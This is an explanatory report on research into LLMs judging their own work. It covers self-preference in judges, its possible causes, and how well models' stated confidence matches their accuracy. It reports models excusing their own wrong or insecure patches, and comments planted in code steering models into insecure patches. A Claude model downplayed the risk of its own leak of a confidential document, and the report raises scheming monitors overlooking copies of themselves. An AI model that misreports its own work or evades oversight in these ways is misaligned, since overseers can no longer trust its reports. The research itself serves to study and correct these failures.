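A model may also write better summaries than most applicants do, so the researchers controlled for quality in two ways. They first adjusted statistically for length, tone, types of words and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The bias was still between 67% and 82% for the larger models, with GPT-4o the highest, but it was 28% for Mistral-7B and 12% for a small Llama model. They then had 18 people compare human-written summaries with those of three of the models. The three models tended to choose their own summary even when people had preferred the human-written one.

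The evidence of favouritism is much weaker when models wrote both summaries. After the statistical adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 12% and to Llama-3.3-70B's by 15.5%. GPT-4o, which had shown the strongest bias against human writing, preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. When human judgments served as the reference, no model's preference for its own text over another model's was statistically significant. The sample was small and the uncertainty wide, but the results suggest that much of the bias against human summaries was a preference for text that reads as if any model wrote it, not just the judge.

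Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five candidates, with a human and an AI version of each résumé, and the judge chose four of the ten. An impartial judge would choose two of each kind on average. Instead, the résumés with summaries by the judge's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and the automotive trade.

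The simulation did not include résumés written with a different model. An applicant who used one might have gained much of the same advantage, so the 23% to 60% is a better measure of the disadvantage of submitting a human-written summary than of the benefit of guessing the employer's model. Real applicants also differ in experience and skills, which would probably matter more than the wording of a summary.

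The researchers tried two remedies on three judges. In the first, they instructed the judge to focus on the quality of the content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written each résumé. In the second, they took a majority vote among the judge and two small Llama models that had shown little self-preference.

| Judge | Original bias | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
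|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote appears to work better, but its lower bias is not enough to show that the small models improved the choices, because adding judges that chose at random would also reduce the measured bias. If two coin tosses replaced the small models, they would outvote GPT-4o a quarter of the time. The rest of the time they would either agree with it or split, and its choice would stand. Its bias would fall from 82% to 41%, but the coin tosses would also halve any preference for summaries that really were better.

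### How much of the preference is really for itself?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for doubting that judges favour their own output in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. A judge that backs its own wrong answer over a right one may be unable to tell which is right, since it has already answered the question wrongly. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge backs that answer just as often, its choice doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.

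They applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, including those of Chen, Wei and colleagues and Chen, Wang and colleagues, in 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the initially measured self-preference exceeded the control. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own work. When GPT-4 compared news summaries, for example, it was about 18 points less likely to choose an inferior summary if it had written that summary itself than if another model had.

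The control also changed which models looked most biased. On the mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-70B had backed its own wrong answers 28% of the time, but backed other models' wrong answers slightly more often. Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own errors by 20 points after the control, although it had only 20 wrong answers to test. Some larger models also kept a clear bias on multiple-choice questions. Roytburg and colleagues still find self-preference, but in particular models and tasks.

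Two wrong answers to the same question may not be equally convincing, so the substitute could be easier or harder to reject than the original. The findings held when the researchers repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and then using only substitutes from models of similar ability. The models they tested, such as Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o, are old by late-2026 standards. Pombal and colleagues used a similar control on a newer model, GPT-5, in their comparison on shared failures. With this control, GPT-5's bias was much smaller but still large.

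It is also unclear whether longer reasoning reduces the bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges backed their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before voting. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent results, and Qwen models sometimes became more biased. Pombal and colleagues found that setting Claude Sonnet to reason raised its accuracy on IFEval from 84% to 92%, but also raised its ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6. The higher ratio may not mean that it excused more of its own failures, because the ratio also rises if a judge gets better at catching everyone's failures but improves less on its own.

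These distinctions matter a great deal to someone comparing two models, because a judge that is equally lenient with both can still rank them fairly, but they matter less to the van manager. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of being the better one, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers, according to the control. Only the difference of 19 points is self-preference. But a manager who lets the model check its own work faces the full 62%, and even without any favouritism, the judge would still prefer a wrong answer more than 40% of the time.

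## Why do models judge their own work more kindly?

Qwen2.5-72B didn't see who had written each answer, so something in the text must have caused its 19-point preference for its own mistakes. Models may recognise their own writing, or they may favour text they find predictable, which their own usually is. Style and training data could contribute to both. Some newer experiments keep the text the same and change only where it appears in the conversation, or what the judge is told about its author.

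Much of a judge's leniency extends to wrong answers by any author. Roytburg and colleagues measured how evenly judges split their probability between a wrong answer and a better one. Judges that were unsure when the wrong answer was their own were about as unsure when another model's wrong answer replaced it (a correlation of 0.85). That uncertainty seems to come from the difficulty of the question, so the proposed causes only have to explain whatever preference for their own answers remains.

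### Recognising its own writing

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* made self-recognition the best-known explanation. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model two summaries of a news article, one of them the model's own, and asked either which one it had written or which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the better a model recognised its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

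To check whether the training had changed the models' preferences in some other way, the researchers also trained them on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These models showed the same relationship, with preference for their own work rising only as far as their recognition of it did. The paper presents this as evidence of a causal link, but not as proof.

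The experiment also didn't control for which summary was better. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated it with that control, GPT-3.5 showed a bias against its own summaries, as GPT-4 did. So the summaries that inspired the explanation may not show the bias it was meant to explain.

Later studies disagree about whether models can recognise their own text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written a given text. Most scored below 90%, the score a model would get by always answering no if one text in ten was its own. When asked which of the ten models had written a text, they answered almost at random.

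St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute much of the disagreement to how researchers ask the question. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversation, safety questions and code. Models recognized their own text better when they compared two texts than when they judged one alone, and better when the text appeared in the user's message than when it appeared as the model's own earlier reply.

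A model can also identify its own text correctly without recognising it, by picking whichever text is better. If the manager's model has to pick its own van report from a pair, this method works when the other report comes from a much weaker model but fails when it comes from a stronger one. St. Amand and colleagues found this pattern, with accuracy close to perfect against much weaker models and below chance against stronger ones. Differences in the models' ratings on Arena, a site where people vote between answers, accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in each judge's accuracy. The older summary experiment also fits, since Llama 2 couldn't distinguish its summaries from those of the stronger GPT models.

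This habit means that the model claims a text as its own because it rates the text highly, which is the reverse of the supposed cause, where recognition leads to the high rating. Still, models do seem to have some ability to recognise their own text. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well judges would pick their own text from a pair if the other text came from an equally rated model, and 21 of 23 judges came out above chance. However, Arena ratings are averages, so one of two equally rated models may still write better answers to a particular kind of question.

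The stronger evidence that recognising their own text leads models to favour it comes from training. St. Amand and colleagues trained three small models to recognise their own text, then had them rank answers from several models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 user requests. After the training with the largest effect, GPT-OSS-20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and a Qwen model ranked its own 0.45 places higher. The third model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked its own answers lower after five of seven kinds of training.

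They also trained GPT-OSS-20B to label the Qwen model's text as its own, and it then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. A Qwen model trained to label GPT-OSS-120B's text as its own ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. So recognition training can shift a judge towards whichever text it learns to label as its own. But the training also rewards the model for picking a certain kind of text, and the model could keep picking that text when asked about quality, even if it has no belief about who wrote it. The effect was largest when the training format most resembled the judging task, which fits either explanation. Neither experiment shows that bias arises in the same way in a judge without this training.

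Pombal and colleagues looked for a link between self-recognition and self-preference in rubric grading by asking each judge which answers it had written. On the programming problems, judges' self-preference ratio was 1.88 for programs they correctly identified as their own, and lower for programs they had written but did not identify. Recognition could explain this difference, but so could a judge missing the fault in a program, judging the program good, and therefore both passing it and claiming it.

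Comparisons between base and chat models also raise doubts about the recognition account. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes work by Ackerman and colleagues in which the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text in a range of tasks, while the base version, without chat training, did poorly. If recognition were the main cause, the chat version should be more biased. But Chen, Wang and colleagues found that when Llama 3.1 8B rated itself, the base version's rating differed from the panel's by 25.6 points and the chat version's by 0.2. This is only a hint, because the two studies used different releases of Llama and a base model may simply be a poor judge.

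### Favouring predictable text

A model can favour its own text without identifying the author if it favours text that it would have been likely to write. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. If the model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the *n* tokens of a text, given the tokens before each one, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1. A model usually writes tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its perplexity on its own text tends to be low.

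*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the judges it tested gave higher ratings to answers with lower perplexity. The pattern held whether or not the comparison included the judge's own answer, which suggests that judges favor text because it is familiar to them, whoever wrote it. This is a correlation, so something else that often accompanies low perplexity, such as conventional wording, could also be responsible.

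Familiarity would explain some results that self-recognition doesn't. GPT-5 was lenient towards programs by GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, and several models preferred any model's résumé summary to a human one. A judge could find a related model's text familiar without mistaking it for its own. In the van report, familiarity could even lead the manager's model to favour the error, since the old lease prices may be more predictable to it than the current ones.

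Pombal and colleagues tested whether familiarity alone explains why judges are more lenient towards their own answers. For each judge, they took the quarter of all answers with the lowest perplexity and calculated the ratio of its leniency towards its own answers to its leniency towards other models' answers. If familiarity explained everything, this ratio should fall to about 1. It was 1.03 on the medical answers but 1.48 on the programming problems, so something else seems to contribute in code. The comparison provides little evidence about unfamiliar text, because judges' own answers rarely had high perplexity.

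In an August 2026 experiment, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues had models choose story elements instead of writing text. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. All ten then judged the 300 selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. The models' tastes were distinct enough that a simple classifier could tell which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

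Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But this preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a model's own choices should be the most familiar to it. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because they didn't measure perplexity, and a judge that favours sentences it would have written may have no such preference among sentences written by someone else.

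### Style and training data

If recognition or familiarity depends on wording, giving all the answers the same style should reduce the bias. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair, once in an attractive style and once in a humorous one. They removed DeepSeek-V3 from the reference panel. The table shows how much each judge overrated its own answers relative to the panel.

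| Judge | Original answers | Rewritten answers | New style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 18.7 points | 7.2 points | Attractive |
| Llama-3.1-70B (base) | 3.3 points | 1.4 points | Attractive |
| Qwen2.5-7B (chat) | 8.4 points | 5.9 points | Humorous |
| Qwen2.5-72B (chat) | 2.0 points | 1.2 points | Humorous |

The bias fell in all four cases but didn't disappear. The answers' content may account for the rest, for example when the judge agrees with a mistake because it made the same one. The experiment can't separate recognition from familiarity, because rewriting makes an answer harder to identify and also less predictable to the model that wrote it. Rewriting could also hide real differences in quality. The researchers checked that the rewritten answers kept a similar overall meaning, but that check wouldn't catch every lost detail.

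They then trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations. When paired with each other, these models overrated themselves by 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 points for the developers' own chat versions, which had learned from different data. Shared training data therefore seems to reduce the bias, perhaps because the models then write more alike and agree more about what a good answer is. The size of the effect is unclear because the paper also gives starting figures of 10.5 and 2.1 points under the same model names.

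Less bias of this kind isn't necessarily better checking, because models that learned from the same examples may also share more errors.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also measured attention in two Llama models. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token affects the model's calculations. Each model gave its own answers more attention than the other model gave them. This extra attention might contribute to the bias, but it could equally result from whatever makes the answers familiar. The researchers didn't alter the attention to see whether the verdicts changed.

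### The same work as the model's own earlier turn

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, some marked as the user's and some as its own. If the manager asks for a van report and then asks, "Is this sound?", the report is in the model's turn. If she pastes the report into a new conversation, it is in her turn.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in ten models. They define it as rating an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation makes the action look like the model's own. The action stays the same, so its quality and style can't explain a change in its rating.

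Their code-correctness experiment used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong solutions would be common. A model wrote a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code, and the project's tests supplied the ground truth. The grader then rated how likely the patch was to be correct, on a ten-point scale, in one of three formats:

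- In the baseline format, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation.
- In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single response.
- In the previous-turn format, the patch appeared as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

The table gives the AUROC, which here is the chance that a correct patch gets a higher rating than a wrong one.

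| Format | Grader's own patches | Another model's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.99 | not given |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

In the same-turn format, the grader rated the wrong patch higher in about 11 of every 100 pairs of its own patches, compared with about one in 100 for the other model's. Its ratings of wrong patches rose more than its ratings of correct ones. If all the ratings had risen equally, their order, and so the AUROC, would have stayed the same.

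According to the paper's main text, Claude Sonnet 4 was the grader throughout, but according to the caption to a graph of these ratings, GPT-5 graded its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 graded GPT-5's. If the caption is right, some of the difference between the columns could come from the change of grader. The study's wider results don't depend on this comparison. When the researchers tested many combinations of authors and graders, ratings rose mainly when the author and grader were the same model.

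The effect also appeared in judgments of risk. In one experiment, comments planted in the code led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, the self-attributed format made a model five times as likely to approve such a patch. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of its own leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline format but 0 in the self-attributed format. Such extreme drops were rare, but 5 to 10 times as common as equally extreme rises.

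Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use to reason before rating the risk of code, and found no consistent change in its bias toward its own work. The bias sometimes weakened after longer reasoning. They suggest that long reasoning may make the earlier work look less like something the model has just produced.

It isn't clear how the grader distinguishes its own patch from another model's when both appear in the grader's turn. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can check text placed in their turn against what they had intended to write, which is reflected in their internal activations (the values a model computes as it processes text). The grader may do the same, in which case another model's patch would fail to match. Khullar and colleagues didn't test this.

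Two studies, which used different models and tasks, together suggest that a grader can treat its own work differently without being able to identify it. St. Amand and colleagues found that recognition was weakest when a single text appeared as the model's own earlier turn. In that format, every judge's estimated accuracy at telling its own text from that of equally rated models was within five points of chance. Khullar and colleagues found clear leniency in a similar previous-turn format.

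### Why tests on other systems' work miss the bias

Testing whether a model can check code on a fixed set of patches may miss its bias toward its own work. Other models or people usually wrote those patches, and the bias is often weak or absent for their work. Developers often use fixed sets because the correctness of each patch is already known, they don't have to generate new patches each time, and every grader gets the same items. Placing the patches in the model's own turn doesn't reliably bring out the bias.

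Suppose that, in such a test, wrong patches get ratings from 3 to 6 and correct ones get 8 or 9. The developer sets the pass mark at 7, and the model classifies every patch correctly. In use, the model writes its own patches and rates them in the same conversation. If it gives its own wrong patches two extra points, those that would have received 5 or 6 pass. The test therefore overstated how well the model grades its own patches, even though it accurately measured how well the model grades other people's code.

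RubricBench and GER-Eval have the same limitation, because their judges graded work that other systems had written. Even a study of self-grading can miss the effect if the model grades its work in a new conversation. The models that accepted 71% of their wrong answers about medical images judged those answers in a new conversation, so this bias doesn't explain their leniency. They might have accepted more in the original conversation.

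The bias can persist when models grade work that isn't their own. Khullar and colleagues also used 200 scenarios that the graders hadn't produced, with an assistant facing scam emails, fake technical support and similar hazards. Attributing the work to the grader still noticeably lowered some risk ratings. A test with fixed scenarios can therefore reveal some of the bias, but a low result doesn't rule it out.

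### Do labels change the verdict?

A conversation that implies a grader wrote the work makes the grader lenient, but Khullar and colleagues found that stating the author outright had little effect. They showed graders identical insecure patches in the baseline format and either said that the grader had written them, said that another model had, or didn't mention the author. Each grader's average risk ratings were usually within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The self-attributed formats lowered the ratings much more.

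Chae and colleagues seem to have found the opposite with their story selections. For each judge, they made 40 pairs, each with one of the judge's own selections and one by another model, matched on the scores the judge had given them without labels. The judge then rated each selection separately, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled as the work of "another language model". The labels named no model, so a model's reputation couldn't affect the result.

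Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7, and their true source had no detectable effect. All ten judges gave higher scores under this "self" label than under the "other" label, which attributed the work to another model. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges gave higher scores under "self" and lower scores under "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under "self", while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under "other". Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but more under "other".

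| | Khullar and colleagues | Chae and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Insecure patches | Selections of story elements |
| Judgment | Security risk | Originality, coherence and similar qualities |
| Difference between labels | Usually within 0.5 points | 0.43 points |
| Share of the scale's range | Up to about 5% | About 7% |

The results conflict less than their descriptions suggest. Khullar and colleagues call the effect weak because they compare it with the much larger effect of position in the conversation. Chae and colleagues collected 4,800 ratings of closely matched items, enough to detect a small but consistent shift. An effect of similar size could look negligible in the first study and be statistically clear in the second.

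The type of task could also matter. An insecure patch contains a specific fault that a grader can find regardless of the label. The originality of a set of story elements can't be settled by finding a fact like that, so a label has more room to influence the score. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, the "self" label raised the overall score by only 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. It raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered those for feasibility. They haven't tested tasks with verifiable answers. Their models are also newer than those in the other study, which could also explain the difference. Testing both kinds of task with the same models and labels would help separate these explanations.

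In the earlier summary experiment, researchers swapped the labels on two sets of news summaries. On one set, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to preferring whichever summary carried their own name. On the other set, their preferences didn't clearly change, and Llama 2's didn't clearly change on either set.

Chae and colleagues see their result as broadly supporting the self-recognition account, since a judge's belief about who wrote a piece of work can affect the score it gives. But a label supplies that belief, so the result doesn't show that judges form it themselves when they see unlabelled work.

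### Bias without a motive

The experiments above can all be explained without assuming that models grade their own work leniently to protect themselves. A judge that gives higher scores to text it finds predictable will favour its own answers, even if authorship plays no part in the score. A judge that labels every good answer as its own will appear to recognise its own work. The "self" label also lowered the feasibility scores of the research proposals, which doesn't fit a simple motive of self-promotion.

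Khullar and colleagues compare self-attribution bias with commitment bias in people, who may persist with a failing plan because they started it. They suggest that training models to behave consistently within a conversation could have a similar effect. A model that has just presented a patch as a solution would then tend to keep treating it as one. This is a hypothesis, as their experiments measure what the models do but don't establish why.

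The distinction matters for research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A scheming model asked to monitor copies of itself might deliberately overlook their harmful actions. Khullar and colleagues consider scheming very unlikely in the models they tested, yet those models under-reported their own risky actions. A lenient self-grade is therefore not decisive evidence of scheming, and a model that isn't scheming may still grade itself too leniently.

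## Does a model's stated confidence track whether it is right?

The manager's model stated 95% confidence in its van report. Researchers also estimate a model's confidence from the probability it assigns to its answer, and from how often it repeats the answer when asked again. These measures can disagree widely, and all of them can be high for a wrong answer.

### Three sources of confidence

Suppose the manager asks her model for the monthly lease price of a van, and it answers 310. Anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can see what probability it gave "310". For a multiple-choice question, researchers compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. In a related method, P(True), they show the model a question and an answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probability of the token "true". Developers of closed models often don't release these probabilities.

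Measuring agreement requires only the model's text output. The manager asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in how the model picks tokens, and if eight answers are 310, the agreement is 80%. This takes more compute than asking once. It also needs a rule for when two answers count as the same, which is easy to write for a price but hard for a report.

Stated confidence is the cheapest of the three, since the model only has to give a number, either with the answer or afterwards.

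The three sources can disagree because they measure different things. The probability of an answer depends on its wording as well as its truth, so "310" and "about 310 a month" split the probability between them. A report of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, would have an overall probability of about 0.004%, however sound it was. Reasoning can instead inflate the probability. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that has just written that the answer should be C will assign a very high probability to C.

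Agreement measures how stable an answer is, so it is high whenever a model repeats the same mistake, such as an old lease price. Stated confidence is generated text and can change with the wording of the request. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models how confident they were in the same fixed answers, using different but equivalent wordings. The change in wording alone moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% confidence threshold.

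Early results were encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) showed that models can predict which questions they will answer correctly, according to *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026). *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) then found that, in models trained to follow instructions, stated confidence was better calibrated than the probability the model assigned to its answer, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026).

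### What chat training does to confidence

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared the base and chat versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, using the probabilities of the answer letters. The chat versions were about 5 percentage points more accurate, but their expected calibration error was about 16 points higher on average. For Gemma 3 4B, the error rose from 0.06 to 0.42. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three pairs of base and instruction-trained models and also found that the instruction-trained versions were more confident, with little change in accuracy.

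In another experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the chat models each of the four options and asked how confident they were that it was correct. Each option appeared once as the model's own reply and once in the user's message. Confidence was higher when the option appeared as the model's own reply, by 16 points on average when measured by P(True), 18 points when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points when it chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high". This resembles the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues found in code ratings. Three of every four options were wrong, so much of the extra confidence went to wrong answers.

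Stated percentages were worse calibrated than P(True) for all six chat models in this test, so stated confidence isn't always the better measure. This result doesn't directly contradict Tian and colleagues, who compared stated confidence with the probability of the answer itself. The models here also had to judge options they might never have chosen.

### How accurate is the number that models state?

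Recent models differ greatly in how well they state their confidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and a probability for each. The questions were split equally among four types: tracking objects through physical events, exact calculation, particular words from well-known texts, and facts the models had no way to know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

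Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time would score 0.1875. Five models scored worse than that, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the worst score at 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

The comparison with guessing may make some models look worse calibrated than they are, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. In the earlier ten-question example, the model that always stated 60% was perfectly calibrated but scored 0.24, so a score somewhat above 0.1875 doesn't prove that a model is overconfident. Flash-Lite's score does show poor calibration, since a model that stated 50% every time would score 0.25 whatever its accuracy.

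A fairer comparison is with the score each participant would have got by giving their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143. It actually scored 0.103, which shows that its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208, but actually scored 0.105. That improvement is much larger, so this one person seems to have been better than Gemini at knowing which answers were right, even though the two Brier scores were almost equal.

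Models can also be underconfident, as Opus 4.6 was on all four kinds of question. Michael and colleagues found that whether models are overconfident or underconfident depends on how hard the questions are. In their preregistered study, 11 models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The models tended to be overconfident on logic questions from a law school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

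Logic and science questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test whose questions vary only in difficulty. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death, then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability.

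When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose when the task got easier, but by less than accuracy did. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people, called the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so varies less with difficulty than accuracy does. The manager therefore has more reason to doubt a stated 95% on a hard question than on an easy one, but she may not know which kind she has asked.

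The five reasoning models in the study, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated on LifeEval. Their stated confidence averaged 53.5% and their accuracy 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other six models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) also reports a consistent advantage for reasoning models. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found the advantage less consistent on factual questions, where small reasoning models were often worse calibrated than ordinary chat models. More reasoning may help a model calculate a probability without helping it detect that it lacks a fact.

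### What it means when a model is 99% sure of everything

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple puts on its devices and makes available to outside developers. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100, but its confidence scores were no better than chance for telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.47, where 0.5 is chance).

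The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8, but its calibration error of 70 points implies that only about 29% of its answers were right. Its AUROC of 0.47 means that answers given with higher confidence were no more likely to be right.

A user therefore can't adjust the stated confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. Subtracting 70 points from every confidence score would bring the average in line with accuracy, but right and wrong answers would still have about the same confidence. Keeping only the answers above a cut-off wouldn't help either, because they would be right about as often as the rest. A user who sees "99%" beside an answer has no reason to be more confident in it than before.

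Three other small models had the same weakness as Apple's, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52 on the same questions, although their calibration errors were lower.

Users could see little else that would help them tell whether an answer was right. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the Apple model's confident right answers from its confident wrong ones, using 15 features visible to a reader, such as length, readability and hedging. Its AUROC was 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The model also confidently made up answers to 69% of 110 questions that contained a false premise, such as that something nonexistent exists.

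Agreement between repeated answers tracked correctness much better than stated confidence did. With five samples, its AUROC was 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school mathematics, compared with 0.53 and 0.52 for stated confidence. When the researchers had the system decline to answer if its samples disagreed, confident made-up answers fell from 75% to 3%, and the accuracy of the answers it still gave rose from 43% to 83%. This required more computing, and the system answered fewer questions.

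Meyer and colleagues found the reverse for two larger models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 99 trivia questions. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than agreement with three further answers did. Its AUROC was 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Sonnet, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement. In 6 of the models' 17 mistakes, all three further answers repeated the original error. Agreement was about as informative in the Apple audit, so the results differ mainly because stated confidence was almost useless there.

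The 0.96 and 0.94 are uncertain because each model made only eight or nine mistakes. The researchers also inspected every answer that the answer key marked wrong and found that seven were right. A confident right answer marked as wrong looks like overconfidence, so a faulty key can make a model seem worse calibrated than it is.

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) likewise found that stated confidence had the lowest calibration error of the signals it compared, this time for models grading answers. The error still averaged 0.14 for large models and 0.20 for small ones, so even the best of these signals isn't accurate enough to take at face value.

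### Does a review improve the model's judgement or only change its confidence?

A review can change a model's average confidence without making the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Only that improvement means the model knows better when it is right, and it should raise the AUROC.

Kaddour and colleagues tested how well a model could estimate its chance of success on 100 difficult software tasks. One instance of the model made an estimate from the task description and the project's files. Another instance wrote a patch, and a third reviewed it and estimated the chance that it was correct. In a variation, the reviewer had to search for bugs before estimating. The reviewers could read files but not run code, and they weren't prompted to write criteria.

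| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average confidence before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after an ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

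An ordinary review raised average confidence only for GPT-5.2-Codex. It didn't visibly improve any model's ability to tell successes from failures, even though the reviewer had the finished patch and the first instance didn't. AUROC was lower after the review for all three models, but the differences are small enough to be chance.

One task involved a dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before starting, the model estimated a 45% chance of success because it wasn't sure of the exact names that the underlying software expected. The reviewer saw a plausible patch and estimated an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

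Lower confidence can be just as uninformative. Kaddour and colleagues also asked the agents for estimates while they worked. Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. It fell slightly more on tasks the agent went on to solve than on those it failed.

Searching for bugs reduced every model's overconfidence, but possibly for different reasons. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by 11 points on correct patches and 12 on wrong ones, so a fixed statistical correction would have improved its calibration without any search. Gemini's confidence fell by 5 points on correct patches and 18 on wrong ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. If these differences are real, the search helped both models distinguish wrong patches from correct ones, but there were so few correct patches that the differences could be due to chance.

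Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, had 13 mostly small models write two solutions to each problem, choose the better one and state their confidence in the choice. A choice counted as correct if it matched the majority of three judge models, which isn't ground truth. Average confidence was only half a percentage point higher for correct choices than for wrong ones, and in 21 of the 52 combinations of model and test it was lower for correct choices. The true gap could be larger, because some pairs of solutions may have been equally good, with no better one to choose.

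Having a model review its reasoning has improved calibration in some cases. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reasoning models answered a question and stated their confidence, then examined their reasoning and stated their confidence again without changing the answer. This sometimes improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially when the prompt asked them to find flaws, but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models are old by late-2026 standards, and the mixed results mean a developer would have to test each model separately.

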